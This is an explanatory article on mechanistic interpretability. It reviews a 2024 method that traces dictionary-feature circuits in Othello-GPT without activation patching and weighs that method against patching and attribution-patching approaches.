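# Patch-free circuit discovery in Othello-GPT with dictionary features

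## What were the authors trying to find inside Othello-GPT?

In February 2024, Zhengfu He and five colleagues in the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University published a method for finding out how a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, arrives at its outputs. Their method, described in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge et al., 2024), splits the network's internal activations into many simple components and calculates how much each earlier component adds to each later one. The usual practice was to alter an activation, run the network again and see what changed.

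He et al. tried the method on Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, hoping to find circuits. Yao and Prakash (2024), in *Circuit Discovery*, define a circuit as the part of a model's graph responsible for some behaviour. The graph's nodes are the quantities the model computes, and its edges are the ways those quantities feed into each other. Their main example is a circuit of attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small, which recovers 87% of the model's performance on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model continues with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and the last group copies "Mary" to the output. Each node in that circuit is a whole head, which may carry a good deal of information at once. He et al. wanted each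 node to stand for one readable fact, such as "the disc on c-3 belongs to the player to move".

### Othello and the first Othello-GPT

Two people play Othello on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. They take turns placing a disc of their own colour, starting with black. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between itself and another disc of the same colour, and every disc trapped this way flips to the other colour. A single move can therefore flip discs several squares away. A list of the moves so far is enough to tell which squares are occupied, but working out the current colour of each disc requires replaying the flips.

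In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello to test whether a network trained only to continue sequences forms an internal model of the process that produced them. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games, giving it only the moves and no board or rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation could not explain this, because when they retrained the network without any games that began with just one of the four possible opening moves, its error rate on those games was still only 0.02%.

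Li and colleagues looked inside the network using probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's activations as input and learn to predict something else, here whether each square is black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer of their own got the error down to 1.7%. The researchers then nudged the activations until the probe predicted a different colour for one square, and the network's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. So the network encoded the board and used it to predict moves, but the encoding was apparently non-linear.

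Earlier linear probes were less accurate because their labels identified discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or empty relative to the player to move, and accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. The network predicts moves for both colours, so it can apply the same rules to both if it encodes discs relative to the mover. A direction for "mine" then represents black on one move and white on the next, so no fixed direction represents "black" throughout the game. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, calls the old labels a pathological case for linear probes. The new labels also made it simpler to change the network's representation of the board. Adding one vector to the activations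 at each layer left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted set of legal moves, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

Later studies tested both results further. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, and concluded that all of them learn the board layout. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran a stricter test, comparing the probes with a baseline that has access to who placed each disc and when but never simulates a flip. The baseline gets about 80% of squares right. The linear black/white probe scores lower, at 74%, so its score is not evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear mine/theirs probe reaches 99% and closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

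### From activations to features

Inside a transformer, every token has its own vector, which Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, describe as the model's running state for that token. This is the residual stream. In Othello-GPT a token is a move, so there is one residual stream for move 1, another for move 2, and so on. The stream starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the square just played. Each layer then makes two additions to it:

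x′ = x + Σₕ Attnₕ(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention heads, indexed by h, bring in information from the streams of earlier moves, but not later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time, passing the vector through a row of neurons with a non-linear activation function. Both add their outputs to the stream, so its vector at any depth is the sum of the embedding and all outputs so far. A final linear map turns that sum into a score, or logit, for each possible next move.

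Probing had shown that researchers can read facts from directions in this space. But a probe only finds what the researcher thought to look for, and the black/white episode showed that a sensible-looking choice can miss what the model represents. Reading neurons one by one was also difficult because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

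The leading explanation in 2024 was the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles, and these interfere little with each other as long as few are active together. In Othello, 64 squares with up to three states each already give a network nearly 200 facts to represent, and flips and legal moves add more.

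A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It is a small network that learns a long list of directions dᵢ, the dictionary, such that any activation x comes out as a weighted sum of a few of them:

x ≈ Σ wᵢ dᵢ

An encoder computes each weight wᵢ by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adding a constant, and setting the result to zero if it is negative. A decoder multiplies each weight by its direction and adds the results to reconstruct x. Because there are more directions than dimensions, the same x can be written in infinitely many ways. To narrow these down, training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the weights, and the second penalty pushes most weights to zero. The few directions with nonzero weights are the dictionary features active on that input, and the hope is that each has a single meaning.

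Some researchers now dispute that neurons need untangling. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons in language models add to the output, rather than what makes them fire. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neither argument is about Othello-GPT, and the sum above holds arithmetically for any dictionary that reconstructs x well, whatever the reason neurons look mixed. But the dispute does call into question the assumption that dictionary features are more natural units than neurons.

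### Patching, the method they set out to replace

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard three-run procedure for finding where a language model stores information, such as which landmark a sentence is about. The first run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and stores the activations. The second uses "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its stored output from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

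A common score is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", rescaled so that 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it fully restored the first answer. Repeating the third run for every component shows which ones matter. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) contrast this with ablation, which sets an activation to zero, erasing everything it carried. A patch from a well-matched prompt changes only the landmark and keeps the language and the type of question the same. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe path patching, a narrower version that sends the new value to only one later component to test whether one part feeds another directly.

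He and colleagues wanted to do without such reruns, which they considered costly and liable to mislead.

### A smaller model and its dictionaries

Their long-term target was language models, and they chose Othello as a test case. The game is too complex to solve by memory alone, and its internal concepts are richer than those of the arithmetic tasks other researchers had used. Yet it has only 60 tokens, and no move occurs twice in a game, which removes some confusion about what a feature responds to.

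They trained their own network instead of using the published one. It had 6 layers instead of 8 and a width of 128 instead of 512, for about 1.2 million parameters, and was trained on roughly a billion game sequences. It reached 99.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% for the original. They used fewer layers to save repetitive work. They also left out dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of a network during training, and this change matters more for finding circuits. Dropout encourages a network to keep spare copies of what it computes. Nanda had seen hints of this in the original Othello-GPT, where the final MLP layer partly compensated when he patched one part of the network.

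He and colleagues put dictionaries on everything that writes to the residual stream, meaning the embedding and the output of each attention and MLP layer. They count this placement among the paper's main contributions. Each dictionary has 1,024 features for an activation of 128 numbers.

The obvious alternative was to decompose the residual stream, as other researchers had done. The authors argue that a single dictionary for all depths would work poorly because the character of the activations changes from layer to layer. A separate dictionary at each depth avoids this, but the stream before a layer and the stream after it would then be sums over different sets of directions. Anyone who wanted to subtract one from the other to see what the layer had added would first have to work out which features correspond.

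Another option was the MLP's hidden layer, where the neurons are. This layer is wider than the stream, and they estimate that a dictionary for it needs 4 to 16 times as many parameters. The factor is 16 in their own model, which has 512 neurons and a stream width of 128. The matrix that maps the hidden layer back to the stream reduces 512 dimensions to 128, so activity along at least 384 dimensions never reaches the stream. A dictionary might therefore learn features that have no effect on anything later in the model.

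These arguments are about keeping track of contributions, and they are good ones for a method that works by adding contributions up. If every module's output is a sum of features, the residual stream that any later module takes as input is also a sum of features, each labeled with the layer it came from. The drawback is that this requires a dozen dictionaries for the attention and MLP layers alone, and each dictionary's reconstruction error also enters the sum.

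To label a feature, He and colleagues ran 1.2 million board states through the model and took the 2,048 that activated the feature most. They plotted, among other things, which square had just been played, which moves were legal, which discs had flipped, and whether each square tended to hold the mover's disc, the opponent's or none. For feature L0A622, the last move was at f-1 in all 2,048 cases, so they interpreted it as "current move is f-1". In the name, L0 is the layer, counting from zero, A stands for attention (M would be MLP), and 622 is the feature's number.

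The features are roughly ordered by depth. Many in the first layer respond to the current move, such as L0A53 for a move at g-3, and some MLP features there also indicate which neighbouring disc the move flips. The middle layers have features for the board state, such as L1M158, "e-2 is own piece". The last attention layer has many features for empty squares, such as L5A336 for c-3. The last MLP layer has features for legal moves, such as L5M733 for b-3, which directly raise the logit of the corresponding move.

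Empty squares come surprisingly late in that list. In the original model, Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy right after the first attention step. The findings need not conflict. The networks differ, and even if they didn't, a probe detects information already in the residual stream, while these dictionaries describe what one layer adds to it. A later layer can add the same information again.

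He and colleagues report that the dictionaries found every type of feature that probing had found, without anyone specifying "mine" or "theirs" in advance. They give examples of each type but no count, and labels based on a feature's strongest activations may fit its weaker ones less well. Still, finding the relative encoding this way counts in the method's favour, because the first probes had missed it. But even in this small model, about 1,000 dictionary features are active in each residual stream, and their labels alone don't show which of them activate a given board-state feature.

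## How can a feature be traced to its causes without patching?

A dictionary's encoder calculates each feature's activation as

a = e · out + b

with negative results set to zero. Here e holds the feature's encoder weights, b is a constant, and "out" is the output of the attention layer or MLP that the dictionary covers. If that output splits into one part for each earlier feature, the activation splits in the same way, and each part is what one earlier feature contributed. The residual stream entering that module is already a sum of earlier features, x ≈ Σ wₖ dₖ, so the remaining work is to carry this sum through the module. That would be easy if every step inside were linear, because a linear step gives the same result whether it acts on the whole sum or on each part separately. Several steps are not linear, and at most of these He and colleagues hold part of the calculation at the value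 it had when the model ran normally.

### Normalisation

Before the stream enters an attention layer or MLP, it passes through LayerNorm, which keeps the numbers in a standard range:

LN(x) = g · (x − mean(x)) / s + c

Here s is the standard deviation of the numbers in x, and g and c are learned constants. Subtracting the mean is linear, but dividing by s is not, since s depends on all the features together. He and colleagues take the value of s from the actual run and treat it as a constant. If s was 4, they centre each feature's vector and divide it by 4, and the parts still add up to LayerNorm's output.

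*XAI for Transformers* (2022) shows why the more obvious approach, multiplying each input by its gradient (the rate at which the output changes with that input), fails here. Doubling x also doubles s, which leaves the output almost unchanged, so the contributions calculated from gradients cancel to nearly zero. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the same remedy as He and colleagues, holding s fixed, and notes that this makes the layer linear without changing its output.

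The resulting numbers divide up an output that the model actually produced. Because s is held fixed, they don't predict what would happen if a given feature were removed, which would change s and therefore rescale everything else.

### What an attention head copies

An attention head gives each position in the sequence a weight, then copies information from those positions to the current one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that these two jobs are separable. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") sets the weights, and the OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines what the head copies. Once the weights are known, the copying is linear. The attention layer's output at position i is

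outᵢ = Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ Wʰ xⱼ

where Aʰᵢⱼ is the fraction of its attention that head h gives to position j, Wʰ is the head's OV matrix, and xⱼ is the normalised stream at position j. The sum covers earlier positions and position i itself. Replacing xⱼ with its features and applying the target's encoder gives the contribution of feature k at position j through head h:

contribution = Aʰᵢⱼ × wₖ × (e · Wʰ dₖ)

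The part in brackets depends only on trained weights. It measures how strongly the target's encoder responds to direction dₖ after the head transforms it. Suppose it equals 0.6, the feature is active at strength 2, and the head puts half its attention on that position. The feature then contributes 0.5 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.6. The target's activation is the sum of all such contributions, plus some constants and the dictionaries' reconstruction errors.

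He and colleagues tried this on a randomly chosen game at move 8, when White had just played b-4 and flipped the black disc on c-3. They picked L2A474, the most active feature in the output of the layer 2 attention. It represents six squares around d-3, and its three largest contributors, which come from three different moves, cover all six. In the table, "mine" always refers to the player who has just moved:

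| Contributor | Taken from | Fact at that move | Meaning at move 8 | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1M179 | Move 6 (White) | d-2 is mine | d-2 is mine | 5 |
| L1M755 | Move 7 (Black) | c-2, d-3 and e-4 are mine | c-2, d-3 and e-4 are the opponent's | 2 |
| L1M379 | Move 8 (White) | c-3 and d-4 are mine | c-3 and d-4 are mine | 5 |

Using two heads makes sense because the model encodes colour relative to the player making each move. White made moves 6 and 8, so "mine" means the same thing at both, and head 5 can copy the information unchanged. At move 7 "mine" meant black, so the information must change sign when it moves to move 8. A head that attends only to the opponent's moves can reverse the sign every time, but a head that attended to both players' moves could not keep the sign for one player and reverse it for the other with one fixed matrix. He and colleagues suggest that the two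 heads have these separate roles after looking at their attention patterns. For each contributor, the main head accounts for 105% to 113% of the total passing through the layer. The figures exceed 100% because the other heads' small contributions add up to a negative amount.

This is a neat account of how the model assembles a local picture of the board, but far from complete. He and colleagues say that the top three contributors explain only a small part of L2A474's activation. They report that most of the others have the same or nearly the same meaning, which they attribute to redundancy that persists even without dropout. That is plausible, since the sum includes every active feature from five earlier dictionaries at each of eight positions. But they don't report how much of the activation the similar features explain, so a reader can't tell whether the three-part account covers most of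 it.

### Why a head attends where it does

So far the attention weights have been taken as given. To explain them, He and colleagues go back one step, to the scores from which a head calculates its weights. The score for position i attending to position j is

scoreᵢⱼ = xᵢ M xⱼᵀ

where M is the head's QK matrix, another fixed table of trained weights. This formula is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in xᵢ when xⱼ stays fixed, and the other way round. Both streams are sums of features, so multiplying them out gives one term for each pair, with feature k at position i and feature l at position j:

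contribution of the pair = wₖ × wₗ × (dₖ M dₗᵀ)

A large positive term means that the head gives position j a higher score when these two features occur together.

He and colleagues give the example of head 0 in layer 1, which attends to the opponent's moves. Nanda and colleagues had seen similar heads in the original Othello-GPT that alternated between odd and even moves, but had not traced the pattern to features. He and colleagues broke down the attention score from token 14, a black move, to token 13, a white one. Black moves first, so the tokens here must be numbered from zero. At token 13, the most important components were L0M847, L0A659 and the position embedding, a learned vector that marks how far into the game a move comes. All three indicate a white move. At token 14, the main components were L0A195 and the position embedding, which indicate a black move. Position is a good clue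 to colour because the players normally alternate. The head therefore gives a high score when the two moves belong to different players.

A high score does not guarantee much attention, however. A function called softmax turns the scores into fractions that sum to 1:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(scoreᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(scoreᵢₗ)

If one token scores 2 and the only other token scores 0, the first gets 88% of the attention. Adding a third token with a score of 4 cuts the first token's share to 12%, although its score hasn't changed. He and colleagues acknowledge that their rule explains individual scores but not this competition between tokens. In their example, the rule shows why head 0 gives token 13 a high score, but explaining why the head ignores token 12, one of Black's own moves, would require splitting up token 12's score too.

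*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of split to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, but the same problem remained. The method also gives the contributions at competing positions, including negative ones, but someone has to look through them by hand to find the important ones. Kamath and colleagues went further than He and colleagues in checking their explanations. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The split suggested that some heads find the name partly through features for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed those features on the "Sally" token, only within the QK circuits of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. He and colleagues report no comparable test of head 0, so their explanation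 rests on the arithmetic and their feature labels.

### What activates an MLP feature

MLPs are harder to split up. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream and passes it through an activation function, and the result depends on all the features together. Many common activation functions have the form z × σ(z), where z is the neuron's input and σ(z) acts as a gate. For ReLU, the simplest, the gate is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. GELU and SiLU have gates that open gradually. With W_in and W_out as the matrices into and out of the neurons, the whole layer computes

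MLP(x) = W_out (z × σ(z)), where z = W_in x

multiplying neuron by neuron. He and colleagues keep every gate at the value set by the full input x and let only the other z vary. They call the result the Approximate Direct Contribution (ADC) of an earlier feature wₖdₖ:

ADC(wₖdₖ) = e · W_out ((W_in wₖdₖ) × σ(W_in x))

Suppose two features feed into one ReLU neuron. Feature A adds 3 to the neuron's input and feature B subtracts 1, so z is 2 and the gate is 1. If each unit of the neuron's output adds 0.5 to the target feature, A's ADC is 3 × 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 and B's is −0.5. They sum to 1, which is what the neuron adds to the target. If B had subtracted 4 instead, z would be −1, the gate would be 0, and both features would have an ADC of 0.

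For ReLU, this is the same as multiplying the gradient by the input. When the gate is open, a small increase in A's input raises the neuron's output by the same amount, so the slope is 1. The slope is 0 when the gate is closed, so it equals the gate's value in both cases, and A's gradient times its input is again 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

ADC and gradient times input differ for GELU. At z = 2 the gate is about 0.977, which gives ADCs of 1.47 and −0.49. These add up to 0.98, the neuron's true effect on the target. The slope of GELU there is about 1.085, so gradient times input gives 1.63 and −0.54, which add up to 1.09, too high. Because ADC uses the gate instead of the slope, its contributions always add up to the actual output, as long as constants get their own entries.

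Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) had already analysed a similar rule in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They proved that one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs, amounts to gradient times input, but with each activation function's slope replaced by the function's output divided by its input. For z × σ(z), that ratio is σ(z), the same gate that He and colleagues hold fixed. ADC applies this rule to a single MLP layer, with dictionary features as the inputs. Ancona and colleagues also proved that the rule reduces to gradient times input when a network uses only ReLU activations.

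They warn that results from such methods are hard to relate to an actual change in the output. In the ReLU example, A's ADC is 1.5, but removing A would lower the target by only 1, because the neuron's output cannot fall below zero. In experiments by He and colleagues, ADC and direct patching mostly picked out similar features, though ADC can fail when a neuron acts as an OR gate.

### How the model detects a flipped disc

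ADC helps explain L1M379, one of the features that contributed to L2A474. L1M379 indicates that c-3 and d-4 belong to the player who has just moved, here White. Since c-3 was black until that move, the model has already computed the flip by the end of layer 1.

Nanda and colleagues had found with probes that the original Othello-GPT encodes which discs each move flips. The model also uses this information. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one disc, the predicted moves largely matched a board on which that disc had not flipped, with an average of 0.49 errors compared with 1.69 without the change. They found the encoding surprising because a transformer has too few layers to replay a long game one move at a time. Their probes could not show how the model computes the flips.

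In this game White played d-2 at move 6, Black played c-3 at move 7, and White played b-4 at move 8. The three squares lie on a diagonal, so the last move trapped the black disc between two white ones. (One caption in the paper gives the squares as b-3, c-2 and d-1, but the main text and the other diagram match the squares given here.) The three features with the largest ADCs for L1M379 all come from the layer 0 attention, and each retrieves one of these moves. The attention heads also add information about whose disc it is, and the MLP then combines the three facts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) also describes the result as an AND of three attention features, which come from the embeddings of the original moves.

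An AND gate is easy to build from one neuron. Suppose each of the three facts adds 1 to the neuron's input when true, and a constant subtracts 2. The input is then positive, and the neuron fires, only if all three facts are true.

But ADC alone cannot show that this is what happens. It would give the three facts equal contributions in that neuron, but also in a neuron that simply added them up and needed no particular combination. The two neurons differ in when their gates open, and ADC holds the gate fixed. He and colleagues have good reason to suspect an AND, since the rules require all three discs for a flip. Testing this would require comparing games in which one of the three discs is missing, and they report no such comparison.

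The evidence about colour is also less clear-cut than in layer 2. He and colleagues argue that specific heads supply this information, and point out that heads 6 and 7 both contribute to one of the three features, L0A629, while only head 7 activates the other two. Head 7 therefore helps retrieve moves by both players, whereas heads 2 and 5 in layer 2 seem to specialise in one player's moves. He and colleagues take L0A629 as an example of attention superposition, in which several heads jointly produce one feature.

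### Working backwards

Together the rules can trace a feature through several layers. He and colleagues start with a target, find its largest contributors, and treat each as a new target. The OV rule traces L2A474 to L1M379, ADC traces L1M379 to three features in the layer 0 attention, and the OV rule traces those to the embeddings of moves 6, 7 and 8. The target can also be a logit, in which case the weights of the model's final linear map replace the encoder. The QK rule explains why a head attended to a certain move in terms of pairs of features, and each feature in a pair can be traced further. Contributions can also be split by attention head or MLP neuron.

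Each step back leaves out some contributors, because a readable circuit keeps only a few. If the contributors kept at each of two steps explained 30% of the activation, the full path would account for only 9% of the original target. He et al. don't report how much of the target their circuits explain, and none of their three examples starts from a logit. So the examples show how the model computes some of its internal facts, but not a complete path from past moves to a predicted move.

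The rule also affects how far a traced link applies to other games. For the OV rule, the bracketed number linking two features is the same in every game, although the attention weight and the normalisation change. For ADC, the link itself depends on which gates are open. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) objected to this dependence in the team's follow-up three months later, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They replaced the MLP step with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. The other simplifications remain in use, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) freezes attention patterns and normalisation so that each feature's activation is linear in the activations of earlier features.

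He and colleagues say that their circuits come from particular inputs, that they chose cases with clean structures, and that they claim no universal understanding of Othello-GPT. In their introduction, however, they say the results reveal a large part of the model's internal information flow, which three selected examples cannot establish.

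## Are the objections to patching sound, and does the method escape them?

He et al. give three reasons to avoid patching. A patched model contains activations that ordinary inputs would not produce, so its behaviour may be a poor guide to how the model normally works. Later parts of the model may compensate for what the patch removed, which hides how important the removed part was. Patching also requires more runs as the number of features grows.

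How serious these problems are depends on how much of the model the researcher reruns. Causal patching removes an earlier feature and recalculates every later module up to the feature of interest. Direct patching removes the earlier feature only from the input of the module that produces the feature of interest, and recalculates that module alone.

### Cost

He and colleagues compare the methods as follows, where n is the number of earlier features:

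| Method | Cost | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Causal patching | O(n) runs of the model | Yes |
| Direct patching | O(n) runs of one module | Yes |
| He and colleagues' method | O(n) runs of one module | No |

O(n) means that the amount of computation grows in proportion to n. ADC needs less computation than causal patching, but about as much as direct patching. With about 1,000 active features in a residual stream, tracing one feature in the last MLP takes about 1,000 runs of the model by causal patching, and about 1,000 runs of that MLP by direct patching or ADC. The model has 12 attention and MLP layers, so the saving over causal patching is roughly twelvefold at most, and smaller in practice because a patched run can restart from the layer that changed. Even 1,000 full runs take little computation for a network of 1.2 million parameters, so the saving matters mainly for language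 models.

The table also overstates how much computation ADC needs. Once the gates are fixed, the map from the earlier features to the target is linear and reduces to a single vector v of 128 numbers. Each feature's ADC is then wₖ × (v · dₖ). Computing v takes about as much arithmetic as one run of the MLP, and the 1,000 dot products with v take about as much again, so the total is about two runs instead of 1,000.

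Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, had already proposed a similar shortcut for patching itself, and the table has no row for it. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an activation a with another value a′ as

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

where L is the output being measured, such as a logit, and ∂L/∂a is its gradient. One forward run on each of the two prompts supplies a and a′, and one backward run supplies the gradients for every activation in the model at once. The saving can be enormous. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, and ordinary patching needs a separate run for each. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the shortcut to score the connections in a model and found circuits better than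 all existing automated methods did.

The estimate assumes that the rest of the model responds linearly, and Kramár and colleagues found two ways this makes it miss important components. The first is saturation. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, and the first scores 8 higher, so it gets 99.97% of the attention. A patch that reverses the gap would cut its share to 0.03%, but softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a fall of only half a percentage point. The second is cancellation. If a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its true effect is 0.1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% shrinks the estimated total to 0.01, and the component drops down the ranking.

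Kramár and colleagues fix most of the saturation errors by recalculating the softmax exactly and using gradients only after it. To address cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the results. They then recommend real patching for the top candidates, which removes false positives but can't recover a component that isn't among them. Their tests measure how well the method ranks components, not how accurately it estimates the size of each effect. Atkinson and Prakash (2024) are more negative in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, noting that the scores from Syed and colleagues' method neither correlate with real patching scores nor approximate them well.

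The objection that patching takes a lot of compute holds for exhaustive causal patching, but by February 2024 attribution patching was available as a fast approximation. Within one ReLU layer, with normalisation fixed and a′ set to zero, attribution patching gives the same numbers as ADC with the sign reversed.

### Self-repair

The evidence for self-repair is good. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on unrelated text, and compared the drop in the correct token's logit with the amount the head had been adding to it directly. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair for many later-layer heads across several families of language models. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token,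 and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair is a side effect of normalisation. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream grows. Suppose the head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit of 15. If the remaining 14.5 grows by 2%, it becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5 even though no other component has responded to the head's removal.

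Rushing and Nanda estimate LayerNorm's share at around 30%, measured on the 2% of tokens where each head has its largest direct effect. They sometimes describe this as a share of the self-repair and sometimes as a share of the head's direct effect, and they warn against treating it as precise. Some of the self-repair also comes from a small number of neurons that normally cancel part of what the head writes. When the head's output disappears, these neurons cancel less, so the total falls by less than expected.

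Rushing and Nanda think self-repair does limited damage to patching as a way to find circuits. A circuit search only has to separate important parts from unimportant ones, and a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair rarely changes which ones stand out. The search is more likely to misjudge a part when its importance is borderline or the repair is complete.

Researchers can also block some of the repair. In their "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to alter the inputs to roughly 3–10% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads to change its answer. They suspected that when one head stopped attending to the name, later heads started to. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they could get the same effect by steering fewer than half as many heads.

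The method of He et al. avoids self-repair completely because it removes nothing. Direct patching also avoids most of it, because the later modules never run. But a backup head that is inactive on the normal run contributes nothing, so He et al.'s method leaves it out of the circuit. Causal patching can expose such a head, because the head becomes active when the main one is removed.

### Out-of-distribution activations

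Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how a patch can combine two natural activations into an unnatural one. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that patching eventually produces unnatural activations for almost any shape, and they measured such shifts in real models under three common techniques.

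But a shift does not always matter, because later layers may not respond to the direction in which the activation moved. A patch is dangerous when it activates a pathway the model never uses on normal inputs and still produces the answer the researcher expected.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to find out how often this happens. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, built to stay inactive on every test prompt, so they knew which interventions worked by activating them. The distance between a patched activation and the nearest natural activation was a poor indicator of these misleading successes. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", it identified them worse than chance.

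They then looked at the same models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons operating outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure reached about 30% on one grammar task, but there they had excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal and then used an optimiser to find others that changed the answer. Their check can also miss unusual combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range.

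These results support the objection in principle, but they suggest that ordinary patches mislead less often than an unqualified "Yes" in a table implies. None of the results comes from removing dictionary features from Othello-GPT, so they don't establish how serious the problem would have been in that model.

He and colleagues claim different degrees of advantage for their method in different parts of the paper. In the abstract, they write that their framework "suffers less from out-of-distribution". In the table, they write simply "No". In the discussion, they claim no "overwhelming superiority" over patching dictionary features and recommend their method as an efficient alternative to ablation.

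The "No" is correct in the narrow sense that the method never runs the model on altered activations. But the method shows how an activation is composed, which doesn't establish what would happen if part of it changed. A researcher who wants to know whether the model depends on a feature still has to change that feature.

### How often do the two methods agree?

He et al. report one quantitative check of ADC. From each of 10 random games, they took the three most active features in each of the six MLP layers, for 180 features in total. For each feature, they listed the five most important earlier features according to ADC and the five according to direct patching. The average intersection over union of the two lists, which is the number of features on both divided by the number on either, was 0.68.

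If two lists of five share k features, the score is k / (10 − k):

| Shared features | Score |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.43 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.67 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 |

An average of 0.68 corresponds to about four shared features out of five, far more than chance would produce with hundreds of features to choose from. The paper doesn't report the spread, so the average could combine many perfect matches with some bad misses.

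Direct patching is an awkward benchmark for ADC because it is one of the methods the table marks as out-of-distribution. If that makes its results unreliable, agreement with them is weak evidence that ADC is right. If they are good enough to validate ADC, the main reason to replace direct patching is speed. The paper does not compare ADC with causal patching. It also does not check its attention rules against direct patching, arguing that these rules are linear and should match it in theory.

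### When either of two features is enough

He and colleagues also describe a case where ADC breaks down. Suppose a neuron and a constant together compute

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

where a and b are features that can be 0 or 1. This is an OR gate: c is 1 if either feature is active.

| a | b | Input to ReLU | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

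When both features are active, the input to ReLU is −1 and the neuron's gate is closed, so a and b both get an ADC of 0 and c is attributed entirely to the constant. Removing one feature at a time doesn't reveal their effect either, because c stays at 1 without either one and drops to 0 only when both are removed.

The researchers think this may explain their failure with L4M319. ADC identified two constants from earlier dictionaries as its main contributors, which does not show what in the game activated it. They add that patching could not identify both inputs of an OR gate either.

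That argument is too generous to ADC and too hard on patching. When *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, *c* depends entirely on *a*. Patching detects this because removing *a* changes *c* from 1 to 0. But the input to the ReLU is 0, so the gate is still closed and ADC attributes nothing to *a*. He et al. acknowledge the general weakness that ADC handles features badly when they work by switching off a neuron that would otherwise suppress the target.

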